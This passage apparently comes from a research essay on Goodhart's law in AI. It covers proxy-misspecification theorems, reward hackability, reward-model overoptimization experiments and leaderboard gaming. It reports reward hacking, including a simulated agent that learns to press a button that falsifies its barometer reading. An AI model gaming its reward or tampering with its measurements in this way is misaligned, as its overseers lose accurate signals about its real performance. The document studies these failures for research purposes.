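The Compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If V can never go below some floor, every state meets a threshold set beneath that floor, including states whose features are arbitrarily low. Such states use few resources, and Compactness disregards the minimums bᵢ, so the set of states within the resource limit is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet the failure can still occur when V has a floor. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))) always lies between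 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order as x + y. With this as the goal, optimizing x from (3, 3) leads to the same corner as before, which is still worse than the start.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where the goal is at its maximum, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy sends all the omitted features to their minimums, so it cannot reach the best state if this condition holds. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, optimizing the proxy makes things worse than they are now.

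| Start | Goal at the start | Goal after optimizing x | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | Holds | Holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | Holds | Fails |

Minimal Balance guarantees only a missed opportunity. In the example, maximizing the proxy leaves the goal 2.4 below its best value, which is also the most it would be worth giving up to learn the true goal and pursue it instead. Actual Balance guarantees a loss. Both conditions fail when, for example, the feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is y. In the best state, everything goes to y, so the goal and proxy reach their maximums together.

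Neth's conditions also require less precision about values. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only that the best states can be identified, so someone who doubts that value comes in exact amounts can accept both.

Actual Balance distinguishes the cases correctly, but it already contains most of the conclusion. The theorem about omitted features leads to a state where feature k is at its minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that all such states are worse than the present. That assumption needs separate support in each case. It is plausible for a university department that counts publications, one of Neth's examples, because no number of papers would make up for their being completely insignificant. For a reward model, somebody would have to identify the omitted feature and find out how low it could go. Neth also concedes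 that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would come.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot can reach the best state if it leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged and people keep updating the proxy to include the features with the highest and lowest gain per unit of resources. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature, but they adopted a proxy because they couldn't. He prefers to stop optimizing once things get worse, though he admits that it may be hard to tell when they have.

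### Proxies that omit nothing

A proxy can include everything people care about and still give some of those things the wrong weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every valued feature but trade the features off at different rates from the goal. When the set of achievable states is bounded, optimizing such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the states in which no feature can increase without a decrease in another. Optimizing some proxy of this kind will lower the goal to a given level if and only if the frontier contains a state that bad.

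In Neth's example, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, so no proxy that rises with both features can leave the goal below 4.25. Even lowering it to 4.25 takes a large error in the proxy. Optimizing 2x + y gives a goal of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64, and optimizing 5x + y gives 5.80. Optimization drives y to zero only when x has 19 times the weight of y.

With frontiers of other shapes, a small error in the proxy can do more harm. If the frontier is the straight line x + y = 5, maximizing a proxy of 1.01x + y sends y to zero. If the goal is √x + √y, this lowers it from a possible 3.16 to 2.24.

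Cross and colleagues also consider a test that compares the proxy with the goal on a sample of states. When states vary continuously, every such test, however strict, has some proxy that passes it but is highest where the goal is lowest. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike to the true goal at the worst state. They call this proxy "not particularly natural" and stress that they have shown only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

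### When is a proxy safe to optimize?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an improvement in the proxy can ever make the goal worse, without assuming anything about scarce resources. Write J_U(π) for the average total proxy reward of a policy π, and J_V(π) for its average total true reward. The proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

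J_U(π′) > J_U(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no switch that raises it can lower the goal.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less to her. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. A higher score then requires cleaning at least one more rewarded room, which offsets the loss if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

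This reasoning assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also decide at random. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5 on average. Another always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 on both. The worse policy now gets the higher proxy reward, although neither reward function has changed.

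Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different probabilities, then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other, and an open set includes the policy that results. Considering only policies that nearly maximize the proxy doesn't help, because they also contain an open set.

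With a finite set of policies, a proxy can differ from the true reward without ever contradicting it. One can build such a proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently are tied, and stopping before their order reverses. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains an unhackable proxy by comparing only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy.

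*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem about finite sets by adding the requirement that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. It also extends the negative result to systems that have the right reward but an imperfect model of how their surroundings respond to them. On large policy sets, such a model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Even a finite set does not guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists for these systems.

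Restricting the available policies helps only if it rules out those that exploit the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a small calculation where the true reward starts at 0.31. One proxy overrates some rare, bad outputs. Flexible optimization raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it drops to 0.40, while optimization within a narrow family of policies ends at 0.60. The other proxy overrates an output that is already common. Policies in the narrow family can still exploit this error, and the true reward falls to 0.04.

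Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the proxy errs by underrating something good. For example, a proxy that rewards clean dishes would be hackable because it underrates a robot that neglects the dishes and solves climate change, though a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

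The theorem about open sets probably does not apply directly to trained networks either. A language model has far more possible inputs than parameters, so it cannot vary its behaviour independently in every situation, and the set of policies it can represent probably contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues found that only some infinite sets of this kind allow an unhackable proxy.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how optimization might run into a misranked pair. In their analogy, someone who wants to go north follows a compass that points north-east. She makes progress until she reaches a wall running east-south-east. If she keeps following the compass as closely as the wall allows, she moves along the wall and drifts south. The compass direction represents the proxy reward, and the wall represents a boundary of what any policy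 can achieve. Stronger optimization meets more such boundaries.

They tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. They made each proxy by blending a random true reward with another random reward, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the fall happens with carefully designed proxies. They derived a rule for stopping early, based on the largest possible angle between the two rewards. It prevented the fall in every case but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

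### Where the premises come from

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the relationship between their robot and its designer as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for relying on someone whose interests differ from one's own. Their proof does not require the robot to have interests, so it would apply equally to a simple program that tries small changes and keeps those that raise the proxy.

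Scarcity, diminishing returns and opportunity cost are still economic ideas, and the multitask model of the teacher paid for drill uses the same trade-off. Neth even supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would not leave everyone outside the negotiation with nothing. But these assumptions concern what is possible and what is worth having, not human psychology. If they hold for an AI system, the conclusion follows without any analogy to teachers or factory directors.

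The model's assumptions may not hold, because many valued things rise together. Healthy people can work more, and an answer can become clearer and more accurate at the same time. In the model, two features can rise together while there are resources to spare, as when Neth's world moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3). But one feature cannot depend on another, because lowering a feature must always free resources for the rest.

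A small change to Neth's example shows how much this matters. Suppose that x can never exceed y by more than 1, as a firm's output might depend on the health of its workers. Optimizing x now gives x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, and the goal has a value of 6.47. Starting from (3, 3), that value rises by 0.47 instead of falling by 1.75. The goal, the proxy and the budget are the same as before, but reducing y further would now reduce x too.

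A dependence like the firm's need for healthy workers may itself fail under pressure. The firm could replace its workers with machines, and its output would no longer depend on anyone's health. Records from before this change of regime would not show what happens after it. Arguments that powerful AI would cause human extinction usually assume that such dependences would break.

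## Which versions of the law need an intervention or a second agent?

Causal Goodhart can occur only when someone intervenes, and adversarial Goodhart also requires a second agent with its own goals. Height correlates with skill in basketball, so a scout who signs tall players will usually get better ones than a scout who signs people at random. A coach who relies on the same correlation and gives his team high-heeled shoes makes the players taller but no better at basketball. The coach's mistake is causal Goodhart because he changed the players' height in a way that does not improve skill, whereas the scout selected people who were already tall.

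### Selecting a high proxy and setting one

E[V | U = u] is the average value of the goal V among cases where the proxy U happens to equal u, and E[V | do(U = u)] is the average if somebody forces the proxy to equal u. Records of undisturbed cases can only be used to estimate E[V | U = u]. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart follows from this distinction. The problem is causal if it goes away when the regulator selects cases with a high proxy value instead of bringing them about.

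Manheim and Garrabrant describe three interventions that break the relation between proxy and goal. In one, the regulator acts on a shared cause of both. Their example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, a skill that partly explains why scores on two tests are correlated. Suppose each score is the sum of test-taking skill and a remainder, where the skill and the two remainders are independent and each has variance 1. The scores then have a correlation of 0.5. If the teacher brings every pupil up to the same high level of skill, the correlation falls to zero, and a pupil's score on one test no longer helps predict the score on the other. Scores on both tests have still risen, so the intervention may do no harm overall, although further pressure on the measure can achieve less.

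She can also act on an intermediary, a link in the chain from goal to proxy. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers the temperature produces a normal reading without treating the infection, so the reading is no longer evidence about the infection. Or she can set the proxy directly, by holding the thermometer under cold water or, in Manheim and Garrabrant's example, by changing pupils' grades.

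The relationship can collapse even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. For example, a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may know that windmills slow the wind. Once she has built enough of them in one place, the old measurements are wrong there, but this would surprise her only if she had forgotten to allow for it.

AI training can count as either intervention or selection, depending on which pool of answers one considers. A developer who picks the best of a thousand finished answers is selecting, whereas training changes the network so that it writes different answers. Suppose raters prefer long answers only because careful writers tend to write more. A network that learns to pad its answers then raises its score without becoming more careful, which is a causal failure. One could also describe training as selection from all possible answers, including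 padded ones that no careful writer would produce, and classify the failure as extremal.

### The dog and the barometer

Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, and that such errors were easy to avoid. Ashton (2020) constructed one in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated dog in Scotland has to decide whether to wear its coat for a walk. Air pressure is equally likely to be high or low in each period. High pressure brings sun in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often. The dog cannot observe the pressure, but a barometer in the house shows it correctly 90% of the time.

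The dog can leave with its coat, leave without it, wait for a new reading, or press a button that makes the barometer read high. It scores 8 for leaving without the coat in sun, 4 for leaving with it in rain, and −8 for wearing the coat in sun or leaving without it in rain. Each period spent waiting or pressing the button subtracts 1 from its score.

A genuine high reading means an 82% chance of sun (0.9² + 0.1²), so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a press, a high reading means a 50% chance of sun, so leaving without a coat earns nothing on average. The table compares three strategies in which the dog leaves without its coat if the first reading is high.

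| If the first reading is low, the dog | Average reward |
|---|---|
| waits for a genuine high reading | 4.12 |
| puts on its coat and leaves | 3.48 |
| presses the button and leaves without a coat | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms ten times each. A2C learned to wait in every run and averaged 4.15. DQN learned to press the button in every run and averaged 2.05. When Ashton let DQN observe the pressure, it learned to wait for high pressure in all ten runs.

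DQN learns from a memory of past experience, and each entry in that memory left out whether the dog had just pressed the button. Ashton suggests that the algorithm mixed the good results of genuine high readings with the poor results of those caused by pressing the button. A learner that treats all high readings alike will rate pressing above waiting, because pressing guarantees a high reading and waiting produces one only half the time. A2C may have avoided this problem because it learns only from the strategy it is currently following. Ashton concedes that the set-up is not ideal for a learning algorithm and that adding previous actions to the dog's observations may solve the problem.

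This example has no second agent, since the barometer has no interests and the dog is alone in the house. The reward is also correct, because it depends on the actual weather. Evidently, a system can make a causal error about an intermediate quantity even when its developers have specified the reward perfectly.

### When somebody else acts on the measure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart by whether the regulator gives the agent an incentive. An agent can exploit her measure even if she offers him nothing. Suppose each possible state of the world has three independent features: the regulator's goal, the error in her measure and the agent's goal. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Her measure is the sum of her goal and the error, and she plans to keep only the states where it equals 2.

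The agent knows this, and he first removes every state in which his goal and her error have opposite signs. His goal still averages zero in what remains, so he appears to have gained nothing. But the regulator then keeps only states with a positive error, and in all of those his goal is +1. She has done most of his selecting for him. In this example she still achieves her own goal, and she would lose only if the two goals conflicted. (Manheim and Garrabrant's version has a normally distributed error with any mean, but the agent's first step leaves his average unchanged only if that mean is zero.)

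They use "cobra effects" for cases in which an incentive leads the agent to raise the proxy by changing something that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the relationship. A player who lies about his height manipulates the metric directly, as a regulator might, and the only difference is who does it. Manheim generalizes this point in his reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post that criticized the adversarial category for being too broad and for being defined by agents when the others were defined by statistics. He argues that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures, brought about by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, while the other labels describe how it happened.

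Garrabrant called adversarial Goodhart the primary mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim said it was the only one of the four types that Goodhart may have intended. Goodhart's later explanation, that people have reason to adjust to a new control, supports both views. So does the fact that British borrowers drew on their overdrafts early because they expected lending controls.

The failure of the M3 equation fits less well. As in a cobra effect, the spread between lending and deposit rates had been constant in the Bank's data, but the Bank's own reform allowed it to vary, and nobody paid company treasurers to raise M3. It is not clearly causal Goodhart either, because the Bank did not reform the banking system to move M3. The Bank intervened first, and then people who had no interest in the measure reacted. Manheim and Garrabrant are more cautious in their joint paper than in their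 separate remarks, acknowledging that the categories do not match the original discussions.

### Goodhart's own version for machine learning

When Goodhart took up machine learning himself, he put the strategic agents back in. With a single input, the formula that a statistician fits to clean data in Hennessy and Goodhart's model might be a lender's score, a + bx, where x is an applicant's savings and b is positive. An applicant can add m to the reported savings at a cost of cm²/2, and chooses m to maximise

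a + b(x + m) − cm²/2

The derivative with respect to m is b − cm, so the best choice is m = b/c. This inflates the score by b · (b/c) = b²/c, at a cost to the applicant of b²/(2c). With b = 2 and c = 4, everyone adds 0.5 to x at a cost of 0.5 and scores one point too high. The slope is squared because a steeper slope gives people more reason to manipulate and also makes each unit of manipulation raise the score more.

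The lender can correct the scores by lowering a by one point. Applicants then have to keep manipulating, because anyone who reported honestly would score one point too low. Each applicant bears a cost of 0.5 just to get an accurate score. If the cost depends on the percentage change in x, applicants with larger savings add more, so the lender has to reduce the slope instead, in this example from 2 to about 1.46.

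These corrections work because the lender knows c and everyone has the same c. If one applicant has c = 1 and another has c = 4, the formula with b = 2 inflates the first applicant's score by 4 and the second's by 1. Changing the intercept cannot remove the three-point advantage of the applicant who can cheat more easily.

Cross-validation, the usual check on a prediction formula, would miss this manipulation. An analyst fits the formula to part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. This catches formulas that fit chance features of a particular sample, but here all the data come from people who had never faced the formula, so m is zero in every part. If the formula is otherwise right on average, using it adds (b²/c)² to its mean squared error, and cross-validation estimates that increase as zero however much old data the analyst has. The remedy Hennessy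 and Goodhart propose, in the spirit of the Lucas critique, avoids this problem by adding the expected manipulation to the old data before measuring the fit.

### Yes-or-no decisions and predictions that change their subject

A published measure can stay accurate even when everyone games it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school used this for admissions, parents might fill their attics with unread books. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a player called Contestant can then change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 2 more to him than rejection, so he will change his features to gain acceptance whenever the cost is below 2.

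Suppose the school wants pupils whose homes have more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. Families will buy up to 39 books if that gets them in. If the school asks for 101 books, every family with at least 62 will qualify. If it asks for 140, only families that already had more than 100 will qualify, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. However, families with between 101 and 139 books have to buy more to get in.

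For costs of roughly this form, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method of finding a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was rather inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. They do not regard secrecy as a robust defence, because outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

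Some responses to a measure are improvements. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) gives the example of car insurers who score drivers on safety. A driver who wants a lower premium might start driving more safely, as the insurer presumably hoped. Whether the response helps depends on whether the feature people change causes the goal, so the distinction behind causal Goodhart also separates gaming from improvement.

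*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a broader framework, in which nobody need be trying to get a good score. The paper defines D(θ) as the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In its motivating example, a bank predicts that a customer will default and therefore charges them more interest, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues' simplest calculation uses a biased coin, but it also works for loans, here with unrealistically high default rates. Suppose each borrower in a group defaults with probability 0.7, plus a quarter of the amount by which the bank's prediction exceeds 0.5. If the bank predicts 0.7, the correct rate before it began using predictions, 75% of them default. It retrains on the new data and predicts 0.75, and 76.25% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate converge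 at about 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, including that the data do not respond too sharply to changes in the model.

The bank could reduce its squared error by predicting 0.9. Only 80% of the group would then default, but an outcome closer to certainty is easier to predict. Using the regularity has made it stronger, contrary to what Goodhart's sentence suggests, and the borrowers are worse off. They needed no plan or knowledge of the model, because they were simply responding to an interest rate, like the treasurers who moved money between British banks. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, in which the data change because people want a better result.

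### Who plays the agent in AI?

Arguments about strategic agents apply directly to people whom a model scores, such as loan applicants, because they are in much the same position as people under any other rule. The arguments also apply to AI developers who compete on a benchmark. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by having members of the public ask questions and vote between two anonymous answers. Its annualised revenue from selling evaluations has grown to $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

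*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could publish the best result and withhold the rest, so they could deliberately exploit the optimizer's curse. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

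LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error. It estimated that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this benefit disappears as new votes come in. It also criticised a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* for using an arbitrary spread of scores. The simulation's results are inconsistent, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

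The organisers are right that fresh votes remove the luck. But a company that tests 27 variants also learns which one voters like most, and it keeps that advantage. LMArena considers this a service because it helps developers find their best model. Whether that variant is the best depends on how well the votes represent what other users need.

Singh and colleagues tried to test this by training models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result does not show what human voters would prefer, because an AI judge marks ArenaHard. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena's leaderboard.

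Intent is less in doubt in the case of Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said its "results were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported in January 2026. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats such behaviour as election manipulation, with datasets as voters and models as candidates, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to come top. In all these examples, the strategic agents are people at the companies, not the models they submit.

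Applying adversarial Goodhart to the trained system itself requires further argument. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a cobra effect, the agent already has a goal before the regulator introduces an incentive, which adds the proxy to that goal. A network with random initial weights has no obvious earlier goal. Training also uses the reward to change the network rather than offering it as an incentive. Experiments would have to show that the trained network had acquired goals of its own.

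Even if no such agent exists, Hennessy and Goodhart's warning about clean data still applies to a reward model. Developers usually check the reward model against human ratings held out of its training, but those ratings may all concern answers from before the network's main training began. The network will later produce different answers, even without any manipulation.

Their equation can also carry over. Suppose a reward model's score rises by b for each unit of some feature of an answer, such as length, and that this feature is normally distributed with variance σ² among the starting model's answers. Shifting the whole distribution by m raises the average score by bm and produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). If the developer subtracts β for each unit of divergence, training maximises

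bm − βm²/(2σ²)

This problem has the same form as the loan applicant's, with c = β/σ², so the feature again shifts by b/c. The shift helps only if the feature is a cause of what the raters wanted.

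## What do experiments with trained AI systems show about overoptimization?

To find where a higher reward-model score stops meaning a better answer, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. Paying people to rate enough answers would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of human raters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Other researchers have since copied their design.

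### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, as a human rater would. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, the researchers could track the gold score while they optimized the proxy score.

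The researchers applied optimization pressure in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured the pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000.

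Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred or a thousand, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model gave the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. With thirty thousand answers the proxy picked one about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Results for single questions jump about like this, and the rise and fall is smooth only as an average over many. (The gold model's slight preference for the pothole over the sponge also suggests that it was not a perfect judge of riddles.)

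### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score, measured from the starting model's. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method and can vary with the proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes them. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is when α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β log d − β = 0 for reinforcement learning.

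| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all the gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers. The gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. (The peak occurs at distance α/2β, which a chart in the paper mislabels as the maximum score.) In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which the score peaks, or 7.4 times the divergence.

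Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to a thousand answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to sixty thousand. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they concede that it is probably wrong near that point.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization pressure. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents reached higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker ones.

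### Selection without a strategist

Best-of-n uses the proxy to select among a language model's answers, but it never changes the model. The scores don't affect how the model writes its answers, so it can't adapt to the measure as a teacher does when she drills her class on old exam papers. The gold score still falls when n is large enough, so overoptimization does not require a strategic agent, or even a learner.

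Reinforcement learning gives the model a chance to adapt. It also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although the gold score peaked somewhat higher under reinforcement learning. This suggests that most of the fall in gold score under reinforcement learning has the same cause as under best-of-n.

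Gao and colleagues relate their results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms. If the proxy's errors were normal and independent of a normally distributed gold score, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, as it did for the job candidates. The gold score fell, so regressional Goodhart cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the early shortfall, the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score, to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization favours answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers may have learned to score longer ones higher, and so give high scores to absurdly long ones. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately,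 and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

This division is an interpretation of two fitted numbers, since the experiment did not vary noise and unfamiliarity separately. In best-of-n, every answer comes from the starting model, so the winning answers are ones that model could write, though rarely. But a proxy's 90,000 training comparisons will include few answers as unusual as the best of 60,000.

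The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. The experiment measures how a small model's scores diverge from a large model's and leaves out any difference between human ratings and what people want. The gold and proxy models had the same basic design, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice.

### Later versions of the experiment

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. To find out how much further a developer can usefully optimize with more comparison data, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers.

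This peak rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the proportion were exact, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not use human labels. They also did not train a language model on the proxy's scores, so their evidence concerns selection from existing answers.

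They also derived a limit on the gain. If gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ, and K is the KL divergence, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The K term reflects how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance from a start that ignores quality. The other term arises because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and even the best of those is only so good. They conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow in line with log(pM).

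Past that point, the theory predicts that the gold score will level off instead of falling, provided the proxy equals the expected gold score given the comparisons. The gold score therefore falls only if the proxy rates some answers higher than the evidence justifies. The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse likewise works if the analyst has the right prior and variances, which trained reward models evidently lack.

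The K term limits losses as well as gains. If gold scores are normally distributed, a policy at distance d cannot average more than about 1.4d standard deviations below the starting model. Both of Gao and colleagues' curves eventually fall faster than this, so neither can hold under very high optimization pressure.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with answer quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

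Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model repeatedly slows overoptimization, but the benefit shrinks each time. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar result from their formula. If a developer splits a training run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy before each, the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and each further gain of that size requires doubling the number of stages. Retraining more often does not reduce the early shortfall captured by α.

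### Stopping in time

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward did not rise and then fall in about four fifths of their simulated cases, even though the proxies were imperfect. This pattern was less likely when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions.

Their rule for stopping early depends on how quickly the proxy improves. The walker wants to go north but follows a compass that is wrong by 45° and points north-east. On open ground, each step takes her a full step in the compass direction, but along a wall running east-south-east it takes her only 0.38 of a step in that direction. Under the rule, she stops when this figure drops below the sine of the largest error the compass could have, which is 0.71 for 45°. She therefore stops at the wall instead of drifting south along it.

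If the wall ran north-north-west instead, each step along it would also gain 0.38 in the compass direction, so she would again stop under the rule, even though this wall would have taken her almost straight north. She cannot tell the two situations apart by the compass alone, so the rule stops her in both. That is why it prevented every fall in reward in the experiments but also gave up a good deal of reward. The rule also fails if the compass is further off than she supposed.

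Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This seems too strong for a series of similar systems, because Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for one size of proxy from the results for others, though they needed the gold model's scores to do it. Karwowski and colleagues' rule likewise requires a limit on the proxy's error, and Aouad and colleagues' rule requires a value for p. Maier and colleagues are probably right about new kinds of systems whose results nobody can score reliably.

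### What a penalty can do

Developers commonly penalise a policy's KL divergence from its starting point during training. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early. They suspected that other settings might give a different result. Another concern is that, under the theorem about heavy-tailed errors, a policy can collect enormous proxy rewards while barely diverging.

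Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see whether real reward models have such tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (words or fragments of words) with both models and 16,000 passages written by a chatbot with the larger one. The smaller model's scores for random strings were close to normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for the chatbot's passages. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

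They then searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise its average reward by only 0.02. The same divergence would be enough to pick the best of more than a million answers. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. Their finding that the scores are light-tailed also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

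Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal would not cause the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the goal, so that whatever makes the proxy score an answer too highly also tends to make the answer worse. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

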